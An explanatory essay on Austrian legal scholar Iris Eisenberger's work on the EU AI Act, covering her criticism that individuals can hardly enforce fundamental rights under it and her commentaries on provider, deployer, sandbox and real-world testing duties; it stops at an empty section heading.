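# Iris Eisenberger on the EU AI Act and the public-law regulation of artificial intelligence

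## Iris Eisenberger's work and the basic structure of the AI Act

Iris Eisenberger (born in Graz in 1972) is an Austrian legal scholar who works on the regulation of new technologies. She has been a professor at the University of Vienna since March 2022 and holds the chair of Innovation and Public Law there. Much of her recent writing concerns the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

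### Career

Eisenberger trained as a constitutional and administrative lawyer. She studied law in Graz and Valladolid, then worked as an assistant at Graz. In 1999 she moved for a year to the Constitutional Service of the Federal Chancellery, which advises the Austrian government on constitutional questions. She did a master's degree in political theory at the London School of Economics in 2001–2002, according to the curriculum vitae that the University of Vienna publishes. In 2014 she completed her habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in German-speaking countries, in constitutional law, administrative law and the related parts of EU law. A second profile, the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, M.Sc. (LSE)*, also lists work for the Austrian Parliament and the European Parliament, without dates.

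Eisenberger turned to AI fairly late, after working on a long series of other technologies. The University of Graz's *Verzeichnis der Publikationen* (2019), a list of her publications up to that year, includes papers on nanotechnology from 2010 onwards, then drones, self-driving cars, Bitcoin and genome editing. She published an article on the power of algorithms and the personalised internet in 2011. She had also worked on two subjects that the AI Act relies heavily on, accreditation and rule-making by private bodies. She lectured on accreditation in European product safety law in 2009 and published a chapter on rule-making by private bodies in 2015.

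Public law governs the relation between the state and the people subject to it. A public lawyer looking at a new technology asks who may decide about it: parliament, a ministry, a committee of engineers, or the company that sells it. Whoever decides needs a legal basis and must respect limits, above all fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The people affected need a way to object, before an authority or a court. If a city wants cameras that recognise faces, a public lawyer asks which statute allows them, whether the intrusion is proportionate to the purpose, and where someone can complain if the software mistakes them for a thief. The accuracy of the cameras matters too, but mostly as evidence on proportionality. The title of Eisenberger's 2008 lecture at Harvard, "Regulating Ethical Issues of Medical Nano Devices: Who gets to decide what?", is a fair summary of the public-law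 question.

### Writings and lectures on AI

Her work on AI consists of essays, papers, legal commentaries, and lectures. These differ a good deal in what they show about her opinions.

Two of the essays and papers are free to read. *Regulating AI* (2024), a guest article in English for the University of Vienna's magazine, is Eisenberger's plainest statement of her views. She thinks the criticism of the Act is justified, but also that the Act is much better than its reputation. The other, *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (August 2023), is a peer-reviewed article by Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger. They used AI-based skin cancer detection as a test case for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which companies can try out AI systems before selling them. They saw considerable potential in the idea and several legal problems, including liability risks for the innovators. Because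 Eisenberger wrote this article with two others, about a draft of the Act, it is weaker evidence of her own view of the final law.

The University of Vienna's *List of Publications of Team Forgó and Team Eisenberger* gives little beyond title, place and pages for the remaining essays. A four-page chapter in a 2024 volume from the Austrian culture ministry is titled "KI-Regulierung: zu viel oder zu wenig?" (AI regulation: too much or too little?). Eisenberger's fifteen-page conference paper, *Grundrechtliche Herausforderungen durch den Einsatz von KI* (2024), is on the challenges that the use of AI poses for fundamental rights. It appeared in the proceedings of the 21st Austrian Jurists' Congress, but she had spoken there on AI and fundamental rights on 3 June 2022, as the University of Vienna's *List of Lectures and Organised Events* shows, before the EU had settled the text of the Act. *Prof.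 Dr. Iris Eisenberger*, a profile from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digitalisation, lists a 2023 paper on data recording in robots that she wrote with nine co-authors.

Commentaries make up the largest part of Eisenberger's written work on the Act. A legal commentary goes through a statute article by article, explains its terms and takes a position where several readings are possible. She contributed to Wendehorst and Martini's German-language *KI-VO* (2024, 1,178 pages), which went into a second edition in 2026. In the second edition, T. S. Zhegu-Binder is her co-author on all her entries, and the University of Vienna lists S. Witz as a contributor on Article 27. She wrote her entries for the English-language *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary* with Thomas Sebastian Binder.

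| Articles | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | duties of providers of high-risk systems | 29 (2024), 38 (2026), German |
| 26–27 | duties of deployers; fundamental rights impact assessment | 29 (2024), 54 (2026), German |
| 59 | reuse of personal data in sandboxes | 24 (2024), English |
| 60 | tests in real-world conditions outside sandboxes | 18 (2024), English |
| 62 | support for small firms | 10 (2024), English |

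The number of pages on Articles 26 and 27, which cover companies and public bodies that use AI systems rather than build them, nearly doubled between the editions. Both commentaries are commercial books. Commentary writers have to explain the law as it stands, so Eisenberger's entries are good evidence of how she reads a provision but weaker evidence of whether she thinks it is wise.

Eisenberger has given many lectures on AI, and for most of them the only public record is the University of Vienna's list, which runs to June 2025. She spoke on border control under the AI Act at Stanford in November 2024 and on general-purpose AI models in Taichung, Taiwan, in March 2025. In December 2023 she gave a keynote in Aarhus titled "EU AI Act: Overreach, Underreach, No Reach". The title indicates the subject but not what she argued, and many of her titles are questions.

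Eisenberger's lecture at the National University of Singapore (NUS) on 13 February 2026 is better documented. There is an abstract from before the event, NUS's *Technological Innovation* (2026), and a short account from afterwards, NUS Law's *Technological Innovation* (2026). The two overlap less than one would expect. Much of the abstract is about the disadvantages small firms face against large technology companies, which the later account doesn't mention. Neither is as good a source as a text she signed, because the abstract only describes what was planned and the host chose what to include in the later account.

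### The AI Act as product safety law

In her guest article, Eisenberger classifies the AI Act as "classical product safety law". According to NUS Law, she took the same view in a lecture two years later, saying that the Act is primarily product law and rests on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market.

The EU has used this kind of law for decades on goods such as toys and lifts. The legislature sets general requirements, for example that a lift must be safe. European standards bodies, whose members are largely engineers and industry experts, then write detailed technical standards for a safe lift. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirement. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, alone or with an outside body, and puts the CE mark on the product, which may then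 circulate in every member state. National authorities check goods already on the market and can order dangerous ones to be withdrawn.

The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI systems. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* describes self-assessment by the provider as the normal case and external control as a rare exception. This arrangement saves administrative effort but, in the institute's view, may weaken oversight.

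The object of protection is new. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, describe the Act as extending health and safety mechanisms to fundamental rights and to a technology used in many sectors. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that nobody had previously used the CE mark or harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. It isn't obvious that these mechanisms work for that purpose. An engineer can measure the load at which a cable breaks, but it is much less clear which measurement would establish that a hiring program respects equal treatment, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about it.

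### Risk levels and general-purpose models

The Act's requirements depend on the risk, and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. The highest level, unacceptable risk, covers nine prohibited practices. Eisenberger's example is a system that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from their citizenship or place of residence. She regards such a system as incompatible with the presumption of innocence. Eight of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the Digital Omnibus, has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

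High-risk systems are lawful under strict conditions. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one (Annex I), or it can be used in a sensitive field such as employment, credit scoring or law enforcement (Annex III). Software that sorts job applicants' CVs, one of the Commission's examples, falls under Annex III. Eisenberger mentions a robotic care assistant in a retirement home, which would most likely fall under Annex I.

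Limited risk means duties of transparency. Fred, the chatbot of the Austrian finance ministry, has to make clear to people that they are communicating with an AI. Everything else, a spam filter for example, counts as minimal risk, and the Act leaves it largely alone. (The English version of Eisenberger's article has "high-risk" where it means the prohibited class, so readers who go on from there to the Act should watch the terms.)

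Most of this scheme depends on what a system is for. That works badly for a large language model, which can both draft a love letter and rank job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for general-purpose AI models are therefore separate from the four levels and depend on a model's capabilities. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible a year later.

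This chapter of the Act separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk", roughly the models so capable that a failure could do harm across the whole EU. Under the 2024 version, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Eisenberger complained in 2024 that the rules for sorting the models were "a closed book". She slightly oversimplifies the duties when she lists a copyright strategy and cybersecurity together as falling mainly on models with systemic risk. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy, while the cybersecurity duty applies only to models with systemic risk.

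### Duties for companies, rights for individuals

If a hospital uses CV-sorting software to hire nurses, the firm that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system and bears most of the duties. The hospital uses the software under its own authority, so it is the deployer and has fewer duties. If the firm built the software on another company's language model, that company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and is responsible for it under the separate chapter on such models. A hospital that puts its own name on the software or substantially alters it can become a provider itself.

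A national market surveillance authority checks systems such as the hiring program and can order corrections or withdrawal. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models.

The rejected nurse has no duties and few rights under the AI Act. Her position is stronger under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives her the right to a copy of the data the hospital holds about her and to have errors corrected. She can also complain to the data protection authority, take the hospital to court and claim damages for harm caused by a violation. The AI Act mostly imposes duties that providers and deployers owe to the authorities. Under it, she can report a violation and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of the decision, but Eisenberger considers this far too little.

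According to NUS Law, Eisenberger drew the same contrast in Singapore between the GDPR, which starts from rights, and the AI Act, which regulates the behaviour of systems and translates fundamental rights into technical standards. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-based Approach to Technological Governance*, instead places fundamental rights at the centre of the Act's risk-based framework. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a law can aim to protect fundamental rights while giving individuals hardly any means to enforce them. The contrast between the two laws is not absolute either, since the GDPR also contains duties of documentation and risk assessment that no individual has to invoke.

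The GDPR and the AI Act apply side by side, so the nurse can use the GDPR against the hospital, but only over the processing of her own data. If she suspects that the software firm never tested its program for bias against older applicants, the GDPR gives her no right to inspect the firm's test records. The AI Act gives the power to demand them to the authority rather than to her.

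## Her published argument: fundamental rights protected but hard to enforce

Eisenberger set out her view of the AI Act for general readers in the guest article of 25 April 2024. The article is part of *Do we know what AI will know?*, a series that the University of Vienna ran with the newspaper *Der Standard*, in which academics answer one question of public interest. The European Parliament had approved the Act six weeks earlier, and the Council had not yet voted. Newspaper articles leave little room for exceptions, and some of Eisenberger's sentences are broader than the law they describe.

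### The sausage stand and the law already in force

Eisenberger opens by asking why a sausage stand in Vienna has to meet more requirements than "a socio-technological experiment worth billions", by which she means the release of language models. At the time, companies could put these models on the world market without any outside quality check, even when a product gained millions of users within weeks. She adds that people who find this troubling are soon called anxious or hostile to technology.

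The comparison is rhetorical, since nobody has counted the requirements on either side, but her point about outside checks still holds. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models now have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they still don't need anyone's approval before a release, whereas the owner of a sausage stand on a public pavement needs a permit before opening.

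Eisenberger also thinks there was plenty of law to apply, including data protection, copyright and competition law, and she sees a "fascinating reluctance" to use it. She gives no cases, but Ruschemeier and Bareis describe one in *Searching for Harmonised Rules* (2025), a legal and political analysis of the Act. They write that public authorities rely heavily on Microsoft's office software because people think it is too big to do without, even though it doesn't comply with the GDPR. Regulators and courts have still applied existing law at times. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. A few months later the European Court of Justice ruled that Facebook's advertising business does not in itself justify the mass processing of personal data.

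Ruschemeier and Bareis explain why enforcing the old law would not remove the need for an AI Act. The GDPR governs single acts of processing data about an identifiable person, but much of what makes a predictive model fair or unfair happens earlier, when a company trains it on the records of millions of other people.

### Her three examples and the text of the Act

The English version of the article calls the prohibited systems "high-risk", but the Act treats prohibited and high-risk systems as separate classes. In the German text, in Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe*, Recital 26 of the preamble calls for a ban on "inakzeptable" (unacceptable) practices and for requirements on "Hochrisiko-KI-Systeme" (high-risk AI systems). Eisenberger's example of a prohibited system does belong to the prohibited class, so the error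 does not affect her argument.

Article 5(1)(d) does ban that example, the prediction of crime from citizenship or place of residence alone. The ban covers predictions of criminal behaviour based solely on profiling or on a person's traits and characteristics, and recital 42 lists nationality and place of residence among them. Because of the word "solely", a system that also uses objective facts about what a person has done can fall outside the ban and into the high-risk class, where the police may use it under conditions. The ban also generally does not cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen, because they concern places rather than particular people.

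The robotic care assistant is a harder case. Eisenberger treats it as a system that must meet strict requirements to protect residents' privacy and dignity. Under Article 6(1), however, such a robot is high-risk only if its AI system is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by a law in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Ruschemeier and Bareis are nearly right to say that medical AI under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation will always be high-risk, but most devices in the lowest medical risk class need no outside assessment. A robot that monitors heart rhythms would almost certainly be high-risk, while one that tells jokes and reminds people to drink might well not be. This test is about physical safety, which has little to do with Eisenberger's concern for privacy and dignity. The classification relates more directly to dignity if the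 robot reads residents' moods from their faces, because Annex III includes emotion recognition in its list of high-risk uses.

Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, clearly covers Fred, the finance ministry's chatbot. It requires providers to design such systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the ministry had Fred developed and runs it under its own name, the ministry is the provider. The duty is only to disclose, so Article 50 does not help a taxpayer to whom Fred gives the wrong deadline.

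### Rights as an aim of product law

Eisenberger calls the Act innovative because it puts fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the constitutional state "before product standards". If she means that these values take priority, Article 1 doesn't support her. It begins with the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI, and calls for a high level of protection "gleichzeitig" (at the same time). According to Recital 1, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. It is safer to read her as making the more modest claim that the EU has written these values into the aims of a product law, where one would not normally expect them.

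Her main objection is that people can do little to enforce their fundamental rights under the Act. She writes that violations of these rights "are not enforceable", that the Act makes no provision for citizen participation, and that legal action against a breach is almost impossible. She thinks the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, which the legislature added at the last minute, change nothing. The Act leaves the protection of rights mainly to industry and to the administrative bodies that use AI. This is odd to a public lawyer, because fundamental rights are primarily claims against the administration.

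The late additions changed the Commission's 2021 draft. Winau, in *Gewährleistung effektiven Grundrechtsschutzes auf Grundlage des Kommissionsentwurfs für eine KI-Verordnung*, criticised that draft for giving affected people no rights of their own. They had to rely entirely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

### What someone refused a benefit can do

Suppose a welfare office in Vienna refuses a man minimum income support after an AI system has assessed whether he qualifies. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use for this purpose, so the system would normally count as high-risk.

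Article 86 entitles him to a clear explanation from the office of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right is worth more than Eisenberger allows, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects only against fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also applies when an official decides using the system's output. But Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it doesn't extend to a care robot that is high-risk under Annex I alone. A provider can also take a system out of the high-risk class by documenting its own view that the risk is not significant, unless the system profiles people. And because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, Article 86 will probably have little effect until they apply.

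He can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, whether or not it affects them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 gives him no right to an investigation or a decision. The GDPR is much stronger here because a complainant can take a data protection authority to court if it does nothing with the complaint for three months.

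Authorities that protect fundamental rights can see more than he can. Under Article 77, in its 2024 wording, they may demand the documentation that the Act requires for Annex III systems if they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Winau found similar powers in the 2021 draft and names data protection authorities and Germany's federal anti-discrimination agency as examples of bodies that would hold them. So an equality body could investigate the software on the man's behalf, but he can't force it to.

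Article 110 brings the AI Act under the EU directive on representative actions, which lets consumer associations sue businesses for injunctions and compensation. Eisenberger's article doesn't mention this provision, which qualifies her statement about legal action. If a bank's credit-scoring system broke the Act, an association could sue on behalf of all the customers affected. The directive wouldn't help the man in Vienna, because he isn't a consumer buying something and the welfare office isn't a trader.

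His best remedies lie outside the AI Act, which expressly preserves them in recital 9. Under the GDPR he can ask for his data and, if the decision was fully automated, for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The European Court of Justice strengthened this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. In December 2023, the court had already ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

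Constitutional and administrative law give him further protection. The welfare office has to give reasons for its refusal. He can appeal to the Vienna administrative court, and if he loses there, he can argue before the Constitutional Court that the judgment violates his constitutional rights, such as the right to equal treatment. He can also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Austria. The Constitutional Court has been willing to intervene in cases about software. In 2019 it struck down rules that would have let the police secretly install surveillance programs on people's devices, although members of parliament, not the people under surveillance, had brought that case.

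These routes can get him his money, but they don't let him inspect the provider's test records or force the withdrawal of the system. The data protection authority could order the office to stop processing his data. For him, that might have much the same effect as withdrawing the system, but the next applicant would face the same software unless the order was broader.

Nobody yet knows whether a breach of the AI Act can by itself support a claim for damages. The Act doesn't provide for such a claim, but courts sometimes find one in product rules. In March 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's rules on approving car models also protect individual buyers, and that buyers of diesel cars with illegal defeat devices must be able to get compensation from the manufacturer. A court could read some of the AI Act's duties in the same way. A hospital that bought defective software could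 make this argument more easily than a person whom the software assessed, because that person has no dealings with the provider.

"Almost impossible" is therefore a fair description of how hard it is for individuals to enforce their rights under the AI Act alone, but too pessimistic a description of their legal position as a whole. In practice, the pessimism may still be justified. Ruschemeier and Bareis recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud after an algorithm had flagged them. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and families went bankrupt or lost custody of their children. The Netherlands had courts and a data protection law throughout, although the GDPR applied only from May 2018, near the end of the affair. According to Winau, such failures occur because people can't perceive data processing, can hardly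 prove that it was unlawful, and may sensibly decide against an expensive lawsuit with an uncertain outcome. She recommends collective actions, better information, easier rules of proof and strong public supervision. Article 110 provides part of this for consumers. A planned directive on AI liability would have eased the burden of proof, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### War technology and the climate

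Eisenberger argues that the Act regulates both too much and too little. She says the tasks it sets for industry are expensive and hard to carry out, but it gives no protection, or not enough, against dangers such as AI-based weapons and the effects of AI on the climate.

She is right about weapons. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that their use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this covers private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" narrows the gap somewhat, because if the border police take over a military surveillance system, the Act applies to that use. For people living in the EU, the national security part of the exemption is arguably more serious, because it covers the intelligence services. Still, the gap is a strange thing to hold against this particular law, since the EU treaties leave national security to the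 member states and a law based on the internal market would be a poor instrument for controlling weapons. The legislature left the gap deliberately and pointed to international law instead, which doesn't fill it.

On the climate, only the more cautious half of Eisenberger's phrase, "or enough protection", is accurate. Article 1 names environmental protection, and the non-binding ethical principles in recital 27 include environmental well-being, but the binding rules require little. Providers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy consumption, mainly for the AI Office, and the Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce the resources that AI systems use. No provision caps the energy a company may use to train or run a model. Other EU law adds some protection, since the Energy Efficiency Directive requires large data centres to report their energy use.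 By Eisenberger's own argument that existing law is neglected, this requirement should be counted too.

Her complaint about excess is partly about readability. She mentions more than 450 pages of hard-to-understand rules and imprecise language. The page count depends partly on layout, since the final Act fills 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal, but few people who have tried to read it would dispute her other criticisms. The Digital Omnibus has since given industry more time, which addresses her complaint about "too much" far more than her complaint about "too little".

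Eisenberger explains why she considers the Act better than its reputation by pointing to what is at stake. She asks whether people want a world in which technology classifies them and gradually turns them from subjects with fundamental rights into objects. Those who don't, she writes, have to accept that democracy and the constitutional state are expensive and take time and expertise. Her contrast between subject and object is familiar from German-language constitutional law, which classically describes a violation of human dignity as treating a person as a mere object. But she names no provision of the Act here that would prevent such treatment, so her praise is less well supported than her criticism. The bans in Article 5 would have been her best evidence, since companies and authorities must obey them whether or not anybody sues.

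### The constitutional lecture and the other texts of 2024

Eisenberger had approached AI from constitutional law two years earlier, at the Austrian Jurists' Congress (Österreichischer Juristentag), where the public law division's theme was "Grundrechtsschutz vor neuen Herausforderungen" (the protection of fundamental rights facing new challenges). According to the proceedings, *Öffentliches Recht*, the chair, Ingrid Siess-Scherz, announced that a machine-learning specialist would explain the technology and Eisenberger would then assess it under constitutional law. Michael Holoubek, a member of the Constitutional Court, had written the division's main expert opinion. He argued that fundamental rights must acquire new content to deal with such changes, as they always have. On that view, much of the protection comes from courts deciding individual cases, which is nearly the opposite of protecting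 rights through product requirements.

How far Eisenberger agreed with him is uncertain. The University of Vienna's *New publication by Iris Eisenberger* summarises her printed paper in two sentences, as illustrating familiar and new problems for fundamental rights and closing with the concept of a "liberal breadline". A breadline is the level of income below which people can't feed themselves. Going only by the words, the phrase may mean a minimum of freedom below which nobody should fall, which would fit her later worry about people becoming objects.

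In 2024 Eisenberger took up the question of whether AI is regulated too much or too little in "KI-Regulierung: zu viel oder zu wenig?", a short chapter for the culture ministry's volume. On 24 October she also spoke in Baden on whether Europe's legal framework for AI is enough, according to the University of Vienna's *Lecture by Iris Eisenberger at the Austrian Science Day 2024* (2024). Her answer is not clear from either title, and half a year after the article it may have changed.

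### Two other criticisms of the Act

Ruschemeier and Bareis share Eisenberger's mixed verdict, calling the Act a milestone but criticising most of its design. They go further than she does, because they doubt that product safety law can protect fundamental rights at all. A manufacturer finishes a lift and sells it for one purpose, whereas AI systems change after release and are used in settings their developers never planned for. Product law is also concerned with damage, but a fundamental right can be violated without any, for instance when an authority unlawfully collects data about someone who never notices. Nor can a numerical threshold capture whether a decision was discriminatory, because that depends on the circumstances of the case.

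If the problem is that individuals can't enforce the Act, as Eisenberger argues, the legislature could go a long way towards solving it by adding a right to sue. Ruschemeier and Bareis would expect less from such a right, because the court might end up asking whether the provider had followed a technical standard, which they think is the wrong question. They go too far when they write that the Act doesn't even consider the perspective of the holders of fundamental rights. Article 2 lists affected persons among those to whom the Act applies, and Articles 85 and 86 exist for them. Their more specific complaints are stronger. For example, the legislature dropped a proposal to class the recommendation systems of very large platforms as high-risk, so the Act imposes no high-risk duties on the AI that many people deal with most. The Act also allows lie detectors as high-risk systems, although they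 have no scientific basis.

Prainsack and Forgó (2024) are both at Eisenberger's university, and Forgó is in her department. In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit*, they argue that the Act addresses risks without considering benefits, and that it could therefore hold back new technology while failing to protect the public. Eisenberger similarly criticises the Act as "too much and too little", but she wants enforceable rights and wider coverage, while they object that the Act hardly ever takes account of what a system is good for. A program that helps doctors find a rare cancer and one that helps an insurer set the price of health cover can both be high-risk, and the same basic requirements then apply to both, however much more the public gains from the first.

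Article 7 is the one place where the Act takes benefits into account. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list in Annex III, it must weigh the likely benefits for individuals and society as well as the harm. A provider whose system is already on the list can't invoke this rule. Extending it to individual systems would help a hospital with a good diagnostic tool, but it would also let a welfare office argue that the savings from its software outweigh the occasional wrongful refusal of a claim. Ruschemeier and Bareis object to this kind of offsetting, which treats rights as quantities to set against each other.

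## Her legal commentaries: duties of providers, public bodies and testers

Eisenberger wrote her commentaries for people who have to apply the Act, such as judges, officials and company lawyers, and her guest article for newspaper readers.

A German-style commentary prints each article of a law and then explains it in numbered paragraphs, often at many times the article's length. German and Austrian courts frequently cite commentaries, and many officials consult them first. Commentaries are not binding, so they have to persuade by argument. An interpretation carries more weight when most commentators share it, and German-speaking lawyers call such an interpretation the "herrschende Meinung" (prevailing opinion).

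Commentaries on the AI Act currently matter more than usual because courts have had no chance to rule on the duties for high-risk AI systems, which won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Their influence may not last, because the European Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, rarely cites academic writing in its judgments and has to reconcile the Act's 24 language versions.

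Eisenberger and her co-authors cover the duties of providers (Articles 16 to 21) and deployers (Articles 26 and 27) in the German commentary, and sandbox data and real-world tests (Articles 59 and 60) in the English one. The University of Vienna lists the 2026 entry on Article 27 at 26 pages, while the article itself has five paragraphs. Competing commentaries include a 656-page one by Forgó and Feiler, which the university also lists. Her entries are not free to read, so we can tell from public sources which provisions she explains, but not how she resolves the doubtful points in them. The 2024 entries predate the Digital Omnibus, which changed Articles 17, 27 and 60.

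### The vendor's duties

Suppose a city receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year, about 80 per working day. It buys a program that sorts them into "probably entitled", "unclear" and "probably not entitled". An official still decides every case. The program is high-risk under Annex III, like the welfare office's system in Vienna. The vendor is its provider and the city is its deployer.

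Article 16 lists twelve duties for providers. The most demanding is the quality management system in Article 17, a set of written procedures covering thirteen subjects, including the design of the AI system, the handling of data, tests before, during and after development, and the reporting of serious incidents. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each subject. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows only one change to Article 17. Providers could already scale the quality management system to their size, and the article now mentions medium-sized companies as well as small ones. The required level of protection stays the same.

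Before selling the program, the vendor has to carry out its own conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the program in an EU database. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

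After the sale, the vendor must keep the technical documentation for ten years (Article 18) and the program's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them (Article 19). If the city refuses an applicant and her appeal takes a year, the documents describing the program will still exist, but the record of how it handled her application may be gone. Article 19 does require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for benefit decisions arguably means at least as long as an appeal normally lasts. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The Act doesn't settle the point, which is a typical question for a commentary.

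If the vendor then discovers that the program misreads the irregular income of self-employed people, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately and to tell the city. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Under Article 21, the vendor must hand over documents and logs when an authority gives reasons for requesting them. The authority must keep them confidential, so the self-employed applicants will not normally see them.

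### Tests on old files and on real applicants

The vendor can hardly test such a program without realistic data, and the city has 100,000 applications from five years of files. But the applicants gave their details to get a benefit, and data protection law restricts reusing those details for another purpose.

Article 59 permits such reuse inside a regulatory sandbox, without asking the people concerned, if the vendor meets ten conditions. The program must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas, including the efficiency and quality of public administration. The vendor must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be sufficient. The vendor must keep the files in a separate, protected environment, watch for high risks to the people in them, and delete the data when the sandbox project ends. Its work in the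 sandbox must not lead to decisions about those people, so if the test finds a family that seems to have been overpaid, the city can't use that result to reclaim money. The authority must publish a short summary of the project.

The condition about need may be less strict than it looks. Checking whether the program treats single parents worse than couples clearly counts, because the Act requires providers to look for bias. But the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and more data usually makes a program more accurate, so a vendor could claim to need almost any file. The rules on separation, deletion and effects on individuals probably give firmer protection. National law can also block this use of data entirely, because Article 59 leaves in place laws that limit certain data to purposes named in those laws.

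Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger worried in 2023 about liability risks for companies in regulatory sandboxes. The final Act removes only some of these risks. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to third parties.

The Digital Omnibus added another way to use sensitive data, outside the sandbox. The new Article 4a exceptionally allows the city, as well as the vendor, to process data about health or ethnic origin, for example, to find and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The article expressly creates no duty for deployers such as the city to look for bias.

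Testing on old files can't show how officials react to the program, so the vendor may want to try it on current applications before it goes on the market. Article 60 allows this outside a sandbox. The vendor submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last six months, and the vendor can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. Everyone taking part must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage. It must be possible to disregard and reverse the program's output.

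Consent is the weak point here. Someone who can't pay next month's rent may not feel free to refuse a request from the office that decides on her benefit, even if the form promises that refusal has no consequences. If 3,000 people agree to take part, out of about 10,000 applications over six months, the sample will also probably include too few people who distrust the office or can't read the form, and these may be the people the program sorts worst. The city could make refusal easier by having officials decide every case without seeing the program's result, then comparing their decisions with the results. This would be safe for applicants but would reveal little about whether officials rely too much on the program.

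Under Article 60, the police may test a system without the consent of the people concerned if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on them and their data is deleted afterwards. The Digital Omnibus has also extended the article, which originally covered only the uses in Annex III, to many regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for other products, including vehicles and machinery.

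### The city's duties

Under Article 26, the city's duties concern how it uses the program. It must follow the vendor's instructions and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the city redesigns its application form and drops a question the program relies on, the mistake is the city's. As a public authority, it must also check that the program is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't.

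The city has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Four officials handling the 80 daily applications would have 24 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. The city presumably bought the program to reduce that time, and the less time officials have, the more they will rely on how the program has sorted the applications. Article 14 requires the vendor to build the program so that overseers can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no limit on the number of cases per official.

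Once the program is running, the city must monitor it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the city has reason to think that the program endangers people's rights even when officials use it correctly, it must tell the vendor and the authority and suspend use. It must also immediately report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For example, the city would have to report that the program disadvantaged applicants because of their ethnic origin.

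The city must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Without this notice, few people would know that they could ask for an explanation under Article 86. Employers must also inform their workers before they use a high-risk system that the workers "will be subject to". Whether this covers the four officials is debatable. They operate the program and it doesn't assess them, but it determines which files they receive. If it also records how often each official overrules it, the case for informing them is much stronger.

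### The fundamental rights impact assessment

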